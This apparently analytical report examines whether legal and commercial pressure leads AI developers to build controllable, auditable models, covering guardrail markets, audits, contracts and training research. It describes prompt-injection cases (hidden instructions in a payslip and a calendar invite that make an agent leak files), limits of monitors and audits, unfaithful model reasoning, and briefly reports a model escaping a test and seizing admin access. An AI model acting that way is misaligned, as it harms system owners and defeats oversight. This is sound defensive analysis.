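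The existing demand is for fixed versions, early notice and longer support. Developers and cloud companies already offer some of this, which helps banks that have validation teams. Bank supervisors may also become stricter. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators were stepping up their work on AI in October because some feared for financial stability. If many banks relied on one model and it failed after an update, each bank's own validation would offer little protection, and supervisors would have a reason to question the developer directly.

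## Spending on guardrails, monitoring, governance software and audits

A bank that can't persuade a frontier developer to change its model can buy guardrail and monitoring software for it from other companies. Spending on such software is one of the few direct measures of how much customers will pay for AI they can control and check.

### One loan application, six steps

Suppose an applicant uploads the payslip with hidden instructions from the earlier example to a loan tool that has every kind of product. The table shows how the tool handles the payslip. A gateway is software that all calls to a model pass through.

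| Step | What the software does | Duty that vendors can sell it to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Scans the payslip for hidden instructions before the model reads it | Cybersecurity (AI Act, Article 15) |
| Model call | A gateway sends the file to an approved model version, limits the data and tools the model can use, and lets an officer stop it | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Output filter | Checks the recommendation, for example for reasons outside the bank's approved list | Specific reasons for a refusal (American credit law) |
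| Stored trace | Saves the file, the model version, each intermediate step, the recommendation and the time | Logging (Article 12) |
| Evaluation | Reruns old applications and known attacks, and reports how often the tool fails | Risk management (Article 9) and model validation |
| Governance register | Lists the tool's owner, purpose, risk category and latest test results | Technical documentation and quality management (Articles 11 and 17) |

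The filters are often smaller models. They sort text into fixed categories, such as self-harm or hate speech, and block or flag any match, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains. Companies like them because they can update a filter without changing the main model. But a filter relies only on the categories and examples its makers gave it, so it can miss subtler harms and harmful text in other languages.

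Vendors of AI testing and monitoring tools openly appeal to legal pressure. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes two such products. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack methods against a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds. Fiddler traces an agent's decisions and creates records for audits. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says "the model did it" won't satisfy a regulator who asks what an agent did.

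Only the model call depends directly on how the frontier developer trains its model. The bank could buy the other five steps without the developer knowing.

### A small market with fuzzy edges

The research company Gartner publishes the most detailed estimates of this spending. In August, Gartner (2026) put the market for "securing AI" at $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% on 2025. The estimate covers software that helps organisations use AI safely, responsibly and legally.

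| Segment | 2026, $ million | 2027 forecast, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Application security | 508 | 851 |
| Usage control | 433 | 749 |
| Governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| Gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Nearly half of the total is in "other", and Gartner attributes the growth mainly to cyberthreats and vulnerable software. Companies would probably spend much of this money without any AI law, because they don't want an agent to leak their customers' data.

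Governance platforms are the segment most closely tied to regulation, but Gartner's spending figures for them conflict. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, forecast spending of $492 million in 2026. By August, Gartner's figure for the same year was $275 million, 44% lower. Gartner may have narrowed its definition or cut its forecast.

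Both figures are small compared with what customers pay for the AI itself. In July, Gartner (2026) projected that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms this year. For every $100 of that, they spend about $4.40 on securing AI, including between 43 and 77 cents on governance platforms.

In May, Gartner (2026) forecast $51 billion of spending on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, 18 times the August total. That figure presumably includes security products that use AI as well as products that protect AI, so it's a poor measure of demand for controllable models.

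Gartner sells research to technology vendors and their customers, and both have more reason to buy it when a market seems to be growing fast. Its 2026 figures are more useful than its forecasts, but they are still estimates.

### Who is buying the vendors

Security companies have made most of the large acquisitions. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight deals over about 18 months, including Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI for $650 million and Check Point's purchase of Lakera for about $300 million. The listed prices total roughly $2.5 billion. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted talent and speed, and above all didn't want to be the only big vendor with nothing to say about AI security.

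The deals have continued. Varonis bought the AI risk-management company AllTrue.ai in February 2026 (TechRepublic, *Varonis Acquires AllTrue to Strengthen AI Security Capabilities*, 2026), and Fortinet bought Virtue AI, which tests AI systems and protects them in use, according to The CyberWire. In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, for a reported $400 million and $95 million respectively. On 3 December F5, which manages and protects network traffic, agreed to pay about $700 million for the agent-security company Zenity (Otto, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, 2026). That price is a quarter of Gartner's estimate for the whole market this year, so F5 is paying for expected growth rather than present demand.

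Companies that sell cloud software and tools for building AI have bought vendors too:

- Snyk, which checks software for security flaws, bought Invariant Labs in June 2025 (Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025)).
- Databricks bought Antimatter, which controls what AI agents can access (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber M&A Roundup* (2026)).
- Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI for its security, governance and compliance tools (SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026)).
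- Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI in September 2026, Latham & Watkins (2026) announced.

Red Hat calls guardrails and safety testing "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement, in explaining its purchase of the model-testing company Chatterbox Labs. If every platform includes them, customers may stop paying for them separately, and spending figures would then understate how many companies use them.

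Frontier developers have made smaller deals. Humanloop helped companies test and monitor language models. Anthropic hired its founders and about a dozen of its engineers but didn't buy its assets, according to Data Phoenix's *Humanloop's team joins Anthropic as competition in the enterprise AI market tightens*. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses. The price is undisclosed, but investors had reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million the year before (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*).

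### Compliance features from the developers

According to OpenAI (2026), Promptfoo's automated attacks will become a standard part of OpenAI Frontier, the company's platform for building and running agents. The platform will also help customers document their tests, monitor changes over time and meet growing expectations about compliance. This is convenient for a bank already on the platform, but the bank's auditor might reasonably question why the company that built the model also supplies the tests.

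Developers already sold simpler features. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both let large customers export records of their employees' conversations to compliance software. OpenAI also let these customers choose how long it kept their data and, for some services, have it stored or processed in Europe. These features help with record-keeping and privacy law, and a developer can add them without retraining a model. They can conflict, because a bank that asks the developer to keep no data has to store its own logs to satisfy the AI Act.

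Of these features, only moderation models involve training. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes OpenAI's Moderation API, which labels text by type of harm, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which also rates severity. Each vendor trains a separate classifier without changing the frontier model.

### How much demand a filter absorbs

If a security company's filter satisfies a bank's auditor, the bank has no legal reason to ask the AI developer for a model that ignores hidden instructions. The developer still sells the model, so it has one less reason to train it to ignore them.

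Model developers may end up selling the filters too. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care says he expects gateways and model providers' own guardrails to absorb standalone detectors of hidden instructions. A developer selling such guardrails would have a product that is worth more when its model is easier to fool.

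How much demand for training survives depends on how much the filter misses. Suppose a tool handles N applications a year, the model makes a harmful error in a share r of them, the filter misses a share m of those errors, and each one that gets through costs L. The expected loss is

N × r × m × L

With 100,000 applications, an error rate of 1% and a cost of $2,000 per error, the bank would lose $2 million a year without a filter. Training that halved the error rate would save it $1 million. If the bank already had a filter that missed 35% of errors, the same training would save only $350,000, and with a filter that missed 5%, only $50,000. (This assumes that the filter is equally good at catching the errors that training would remove.)

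Recent tests suggest that m is often large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that two widely used filter models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items respectively. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models and found the opposite weakness in the ShieldGemma models, which blocked safe text more often than they let unsafe text through. A filter's error rate evidently depends heavily on the test, so a bank has reason to be wary of a single advertised accuracy figure.

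Filters can also do well on familiar tests and badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones, perhaps because its training data had included the public ones. Another filter's score dropped by only 6.5 points. All ten are downloadable models, some a couple of years old, and the newest commercial filters may do better. The tests also concern harmful content in general, so the results may not apply to loan files.

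False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads contain hidden instructions, and a filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the clean files. Staff would have to check about 2,090 files to find those 90. A model that ignored the instructions would save that work, so the bank has a reason to pay for such a model regardless of the law.

The size of m matters to a bank that pays for each error. It matters much less to a bank that worries mainly about inspections, if the inspector checks only that a filter exists, because any filter then satisfies the duty, however many errors it lets through. So liability for harm should preserve some demand for better training, while a rule that requires only a safeguard should preserve almost none.

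### What tools can't supply

A tool can't check some properties of a model because it only has access to the model's inputs and outputs. A monitoring product can store the reasons a model writes, but it can't examine the calculations behind them unless the developer grants access to the model's internals. A bank that needed to know whether those reasons were true would have to go back to the developer, or use a different model for scoring.

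Software outside the model can enforce simple instructions very reliably. For example, a line of code in the gateway can enforce the bank's rule that a person must review every loan above $40,000. Software can't reliably enforce an instruction such as "give less weight to debts from a period of illness", because checking whether the model followed it requires as much judgement as making the decision.

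Agents make this problem worse. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote about the Zenity deal that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action". In his example, an agent reads a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction and gives away files, using only its own permissions. Zenity's software is designed to learn what each agent is meant to do and stop it when it does something else, though the software can intervene only as far as each platform allows.

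CrowdStrike has introduced a stop switch for AI agents that works from outside the model, so the agent can't override or rewrite it. For someone worried about loss of control, that is an advantage over relying on the model's training. But the switch can't bring half-finished work, such as the loan replacement in the earlier example, to a safe stopping point.

Tools can partly supply calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. *Safety-Flag* measures this for AI moderators by sorting n answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gaps:

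error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 loan recommendations, and 800 are right. The error is 10 percentage points. A tool can relabel every answer as 80% sure, which brings the error to zero, but the bank still can't tell which 200 to recheck. Asking the model several times and looking for disagreement would find some of them. It costs more, and it misses the mistakes that the model makes every time.

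### Whether the failures reach training

People who sell or study these tools could answer that filters used now will influence how models are trained later. The tools record thousands of failures that developers could train on, and buyers learn to demand test results before they sign. Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argues that companies now require testing and monitoring before they let agents near live systems, and that AI vendors without them will lose sales (Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026)). However, Ashley was explaining why OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and buying a testing company is a change to the product.

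The best documented cases of outside testing leading to fixes come from government institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, reports that British and American institutes found safety problems in models before release, which developers then fixed. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's September 2025 accounts of that work, most of the fixes were to filters and other software around the models. These cases show that outside testing can lead a developer to act, but they are weak evidence that it changes how the main model behaves.

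Failure data from commercial tools reaches frontier developers less directly. F5 and Zenity plan to use the traffic F5 sees to train Zenity's own models of how agents behave, so the lessons will improve Zenity's tool. Frontier developers also generally promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. A bank's log of 500 failed attacks, for example, may therefore never reach the developers who could use it.

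OpenAI may be in a better position once Promptfoo's tests run on its own platform, because it could at least see which kinds of attack succeed most often. In its announcement, OpenAI talks about helping customers find and fix weaknesses in their agents, but doesn't mention training.

### Auditing the developers themselves

All these products examine a model from the customer's side. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine the developer instead, using information it doesn't publish. Weil, Trout and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many contributors.

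Auditors would check a developer's safety claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence. They would also look at the whole company, because a favourable report on one system can mislead. A developer's public chatbot might be well controlled while its staff use a riskier model internally.

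The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The cost estimates are the paper's own, and it calls them very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, interviews with staff | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
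| 3 | Several years | All models in full, training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 if investment began quickly. It would include interpretability research on the developer's models, so a customer or law that required level 3 would create demand for work that no outside tool vendor can sell. Level 1 creates much less demand because the auditor mostly relies on what the company says.

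The paper predicts commercial demand from three groups. Customers could rely on one shared audit instead of each testing a model, and could later use it to show a court that they had taken care. Insurers could use the results to set prices, and offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Investors could judge a developer's risks more confidently. A developer that passed an audit would win sales from less careful rivals, which can make the same safety claims while spending less.

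These claims are plausible, but the paper supports them mainly with reasoning and comparisons to other industries, such as consumer products, where makers pay for independent safety certificates. Insurers so far ask mostly about the deployer, except for a few that use standards such as AIUC-1. Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could gain from more auditing. The paper says the market is unlikely to be enough, since some developers care little about business customers and others may profit in the short run from cutting corners.

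Price is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a few million dollars a year is very little for a company like Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand. Developers have more reason to worry about exposing trade secrets and creating findings that plaintiffs can use.

Auditor independence is harder to secure because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit. Auditors at Enron and elsewhere failed partly because they depended on a few large clients. For level 3, Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

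Adoption had barely begun when the paper appeared. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and participation was voluntary. The paper counts the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

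Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit institute, to change this. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute mainly aims to make audits possible and run pilots, and doesn't plan to become a large auditor. One pilot, with Google DeepMind, let an evaluator test a model without Google seeing the test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Keeping the prompts secret stops a developer from training its model specifically to pass the test, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests.

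MINT Research reports that Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Unlike New York's hiring law, it puts the duty on the company that trains the model. The law's effect on training will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check compliance with the developer's own safety policy, a developer whose policy promises very little could pass an honest audit without changing its model.

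## What business buyers ask for and what their contracts say

A business can also ask the frontier developer itself for a safer model, or for a promise to pay when the model causes trouble.

### How buyers rank safety against performance

In late 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers. When asked why they switched language models, 46% named security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. "Security and safety" could mean anything from leaked files to dangerous advice, so we can learn little from this answer about demand for controllability.

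Buyers' behaviour looks different. In summer 2025, Menlo asked 150 technical leaders what they had done over the past year. Two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same developer, 23% had changed nothing, and 11% had switched developers. Menlo concluded that performance drove these decisions. The two surveys reached different people, and Menlo invests in Anthropic, so the comparison is only suggestive.

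The gap between worry and action is clearer for explainability. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2024 that 40% of respondents considered explainability a key risk of generative AI, but only 17% were working to reduce it. In its 2025 survey of 1,993 people, explainability was the second most common problem that companies reported, after inaccuracy, but it was not among the risks they most often tried to reduce. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has a reason to find unsolved problems, but no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap.

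Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that considered using AI but decided against it to choose from a list of reasons. One is a lack of clarity about legal consequences, such as liability for damage, but firms have most often chosen a lack of expertise. The legal answer also doesn't clearly show demand for controllable or auditable AI, since a firm worried about liability might want a safer model, a better contract or just a clearer law.

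None of these questions measures how much buyers would pay for a safety feature. A conjoint study could, by having buyers choose between packages that differ in several ways at once. If buyers were equally happy with a $100,000 model without audit features and a $108,000 model with them, the features would be worth 8% of the base price to those buyers.

### Lost sales and blocked uses

The best-documented refusals to buy concern confidential data. In 2023 Samsung banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, promising not to train on customers' business data. OpenAI was responding to buyers' fears, but the promise restricted what it did with data and didn't make the model more reliable.

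Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Fable, an Anthropic frontier model, among several reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue still rose 45% to $16.8 billion. Nobody can separate the effect of data retention from the effects of stronger competition and Claude models that users disliked. If retention did reduce Anthropic's sales, buyer demand worked against auditability, because a developer that keeps less data has less to inspect after something goes wrong.

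ActuIA reports that JPMorgan blocks AI agents that log in with its customers' credentials. A more obedient model wouldn't end the block, because the bank objects to how the agents log in.

Customers pay for some audit features. Anthropic recommends that investment advisers buy its Enterprise plan, which includes audit logs to help with record-keeping (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). But the plan bundles the logs with other features, so its price doesn't show what the logs are worth.

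Buyers have complained more visibly about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and quotes an executive who calls the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* reports that large customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with developers. These customers could use their bargaining power to ask for safer models, but a customer worried about its bill will probably ask for a discount first.

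Buyers also want proof that the product works. *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026) cites a Gartner survey of 1,303 people in which only 22% said their organisation had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first, but 85% of the functional leaders surveyed planned to spend more this year. Sweeney wants vendors to share responsibility for results, which would reward reliability more directly than a logging rule does.

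### What a procurement questionnaire covers

Before signing a contract, a large organisation usually sends the supplier a questionnaire. American universities use a public one called HECVAT, which the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE helps maintain. Version 4 has more than 300 questions, about 30 of which concern AI.

Only five or six of those 30 questions are about how the supplier trained or validated the model. One is about adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand attacks, and others are about whether the supplier vetted the training data. The rest cover topics such as logging, access to data, staff training, written policies and whether the customer can switch the AI features off. Most can be answered yes or no, so a supplier can say it uses adversarial training without revealing how often attacks still succeed.

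The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a longer template in 2025, with 243 controls in 18 areas. One area is model security, and the others include encryption, data centres, human resources and identity checks. These other areas matter because a bank's files can be stolen however well its model was trained. But a supplier can do well on most of the template with any model.

Anthropic runs an online centre to answer buyers' questions, where procurement teams can find security certificates and audit reports. One is a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an accountant tests a company's security controls over several months. The report helps a bank's security staff, but it doesn't cover whether the reasons Claude gives for refusing a loan are true.

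The US government has set requirements for the model itself. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to make vendors pay for removing a model that breaks the contract's terms. This could have given vendors a strong reason to change how they train models, but the order also let them meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results.

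### Who pays under the standard terms

Developers' standard contracts leave most of the cost of a model's mistakes with the customer. Developers sell the model "as is", with no warranty that its output is accurate, and exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic caps its total liability to a business customer at what that customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*. ConductAtlas finds similar clauses on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so such terms are ordinary for software.

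The contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, according to stateofai.pages.dev. An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's legal losses when someone else sues.

The largest developers do offer one. The table compares their standard terms, though a large customer may negotiate better ones.

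| Developer | Usual cap on other claims | What can cost a customer its copyright protection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments | Disabling safety features, or modifying the output |
| Anthropic | 12 months' payments | Breaking the usage rules, modifying the output, or combining it with other companies' technology |
| Google Cloud | 12 months' payments | Disabling or ignoring filters and source citations |
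| Microsoft | 12 months' payments | Disabling content filters or, for apps built on its hosted OpenAI models, not testing for copied material |

Usage restrictions also shift risk to the customer. OpenAI's policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit without human review. A bank that lets the model refuse loans on its own therefore breaches its contract, in addition to any legal trouble the refusals cause. OpenAI also makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account".

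Anthropic's customers must in turn cover the company against claims tied to their own data or to violations of its policies, as ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic* explains. If a bank feeds stolen records into Claude and the owner sues Anthropic, the bank pays.

### How a cap changes the value of better training

Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year for a model that runs its payments agent. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent makes a mistake for which the bank must pay other people $50 million. Better training would halve that chance.

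With a cap of $2 million, the training saves the developer at most 0.5% of $2 million, or $10,000 a year. It saves the bank 0.5% of the other $48 million, or $240,000 a year. The developer therefore has almost no financial reason to retrain the model, and the bank can't do it itself.

The bank can't easily distinguish the better model from one that the developer merely describes as better, because a mistake this rare may never appear in the bank's own tests. If the bank knew that the training cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the cap wouldn't have to matter, in theory. The bank could offer the developer up to $240,000 a year for the better model, and both would gain. The economist Ronald Coase made this general point about bargaining in 1960.

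An indemnity for the full amount solves that problem, because the developer no longer has to persuade the customer. If 1,000 banks had the same contract, the training would save the developer $250 million a year, compared with $10 million under the cap. Those savings alone would justify a training method costing $90 million a year.

The drawback is moral hazard, which insurers also face. A bank that bore none of the losses might give its agent access to every account. A developer would therefore attach conditions, such as limits on the agent's permissions, and those conditions would create demand for controls around the model.

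### What copyright promises changed

Copyright is the best test of this argument because developers have already taken on some of the risk. Between June and December 2023, Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced that they would protect business customers against copyright claims. Once one company had promised this protection, competitors evidently found it hard to sell their products without it.

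The indemnity promises have mostly encouraged the use of filters. Microsoft's indemnity applies only if customers use its built-in safeguards, and ConductAtlas lists six conditions that can remove OpenAI's. Microsoft also requires customers who build their own apps on its hosted OpenAI models to test for copied material and keep the results so they can show them to Microsoft if someone sues. This gives customers a direct reason to keep records, which is unusual among the contract terms here.

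Adobe is the clearest case of a link between an indemnity and how a model was trained. It trained its Firefly image generator mainly on licensed and public-domain pictures, then offered an indemnity a few months after launch. Because Adobe chose its data before promising the indemnity, careful training seems to have made the indemnity affordable, rather than the indemnity prompting careful training.

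Lawsuits against AI companies have cost them more than indemnifying their customers is known to have cost. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated copies of books, but not to retrain its models. The authors sued Anthropic directly, so it would have owed the money even if it had not indemnified its customers.

Anthropic could also face large claims from its customers. Sellers reports that its prospectus discloses "uncapped indemnities", meaning promises with no maximum payout. If these are mainly the copyright promises, they give Anthropic a reason to be careful about training data and copied output, but they would not compensate a bank whose agent sends money to the wrong account.

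Smaller vendors often give their customers less protection than they receive from the model's developer. *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款* (何, 2026) relays a report that many agent vendors cover only infringement they knew about, which a customer can almost never prove. Some define their "software" to exclude the training data and the model's weights, which are the main source of the risk. Small vendors reply that they don't control the underlying model. The report advises customers to demand that vendors pass on the frontier developer's indemnity, and to ask them to cover at least what they control, such as their own fine-tuning data.

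### No comparable promise for agents

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard indemnities cover intellectual property, not harmful actions by an agent. ConductAtlas reports that a change to OpenAI's terms dated 30 September 2026 requires people who deploy its autonomous agents to set limits, monitor the agents and accept liability for the agents' transactions. OpenAI's older *Service Terms* already made anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for the actions they connect to it.

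Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users promise that directing Claude to act won't break the law. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and Warranty Disclaimer* interprets the company's disclaimer as leaving users with the cost of errors in automated actions.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus of uncertainty over whether these contract protections will hold and who is responsible for what an agent does, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents, which may run for days with deep access to a customer's systems.

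A contract also can't bind people who never signed it. Almazora describes an early Anthropic model that escaped a test, found a stored password and took administrator control of another organisation's system. If a customer's agent did the same, the victim could sue Anthropic for more than the customer's annual fee. Anthropic could then recover the money from the customer only if the contract covered the claim and the customer could pay.

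Developers have some good reasons to treat liability for an agent's actions differently from liability for copyright infringement. The developer chooses the training data, but the customer chooses the agent's task, tools and permissions. If the developer had to pay for every bad transaction, it would be insuring customers' decisions that it never saw.

The developer could avoid much of this problem by promising to cover losses only when an agent broke a limit that the customer had clearly set. The customer would need logs to prove the breach. This promise would give the developer a reason to better train agents to obey limits that outside software can't reliably enforce, such as "don't tell suppliers anything confidential".

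Buyers seem more likely to get the early notice and longer support that banks need for validation. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, advises buyers to negotiate a right to leave after a major change as well. Customers can easily tell whether a developer has kept such promises.

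## What frontier developers train for and how large the legal pressure is

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version gives three general goals: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. So at least one frontier developer says it shapes its models' behavior partly to avoid legal harm to itself.

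In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its conduct could cause the company. But Anthropic gives a higher priority to Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, reasoning that imperfect training could leave a model with bad values that nobody has noticed.

### The reasons developers give

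Developers seldom mention the law when they explain their work on a particular property. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to prioritise the instructions of the business that built an app over those of the app's user, and both over text the model finds on a web page. Its defence against attempts to extract hidden instructions improved by 63%. The researchers' motive was security, because an email assistant that obeys a stranger's message could forward its owner's private mail. The same training would help with the payslip that contains hidden text.

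Anthropic gave a similar reason in November 2025 for training Claude to resist hidden instructions in web pages. People won't let an agent use their browser if any page can take control of the agent. Anthropic also added filters, and reported that about 1% of attacks in its tests still succeeded.

For false statements, the clearest account is OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

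p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The paper opens with a model that gave three different wrong birthdays for one of the paper's authors. noyb's GDPR complaint was also about a wrong date of birth, but the researchers present the problem as one of trust and badly designed tests.

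Developers have a different motive for keeping a model's reasoning readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several developers and other institutions urged companies to preserve their ability to read what a model writes while it works on a problem, because this can reveal an intention to misbehave. Customer demand probably isn't the reason for this work. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

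| Property | Main reason developers give | Would customers want it without any law? |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Useful and secure agents | Yes |
| Resisting hostile inputs | Agents that people can trust with their accounts | Yes |
| Fewer false statements | Reliability and trust | Yes |
| Readable reasoning | Detecting dangerous behaviour | A little |
| Interpretability | Finding hidden faults in powerful models | In a few industries |

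The first three rows show why it is hard to tell how much the law matters. A bank, a games studio and a hobbyist all want an agent that doesn't delete the wrong files. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those customers would hand over more work and pay more if agents became more reliable, so Anthropic would train for reliable instruction-following even if the AI Act didn't exist.

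### Where the law and customers want different things

Properties that the law favours but ordinary customers don't are better evidence of legal pressure. One example is the restrictions on teenagers that OpenAI later built into training. Another is watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The AI Act requires providers to mark generated content so that machines can detect it.

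OpenAI had a working text watermark well before it had to comply with that rule, but didn't release it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. With no legal duty to add them, OpenAI followed its customers' preference. But even this duty doesn't require retraining the model, because a developer can add a watermark by changing how software picks each word from the model's predictions.

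American lenders need truthful reasons for their decisions, and software can't easily supply them, which makes this a harder test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether a model that used a hint admitted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. The researchers then trained a model on difficult problems where written reasoning helps, hoping to make it more honest about its reasoning. The rate at which it admitted using hints rose, then levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

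This is training research on almost exactly the property a lender needs. But Anthropic did it to find out whether people could catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning, and the results were too poor to help a bank explain why it refused a loan.

Anthropic also loses some sales by turning away customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. Sacra reports the company's estimate that these customers brought in 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. But the figure covers many kinds of violation, and developers usually enforce their terms by closing accounts rather than by retraining a model.

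### Who pays for interpretability

Developers themselves fund much of the interpretability research on frontier models, and governments, universities and charities fund some of the rest. Amodei's main argument for this research, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), is that people need to be able to find deception and other hidden faults in models before the models become extremely powerful.

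Amodei also made a commercial argument that fits the hypothesis unusually well. He wrote that lenders can't use some models for mortgage decisions because the law requires lenders to explain those decisions. Anthropic would therefore try to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations.

A year and a half later, there is little sign of such sales. Sacra's profile covers Anthropic's subscriptions, model usage, agent hosting and security reviews, but no interpretability product. It does describe FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 and has no plans to deploy. It would let a developer commit to one version of a model and later prove that a particular output came from it, without revealing the weights. Such a proof might help a bank supervisor check an old loan decision.

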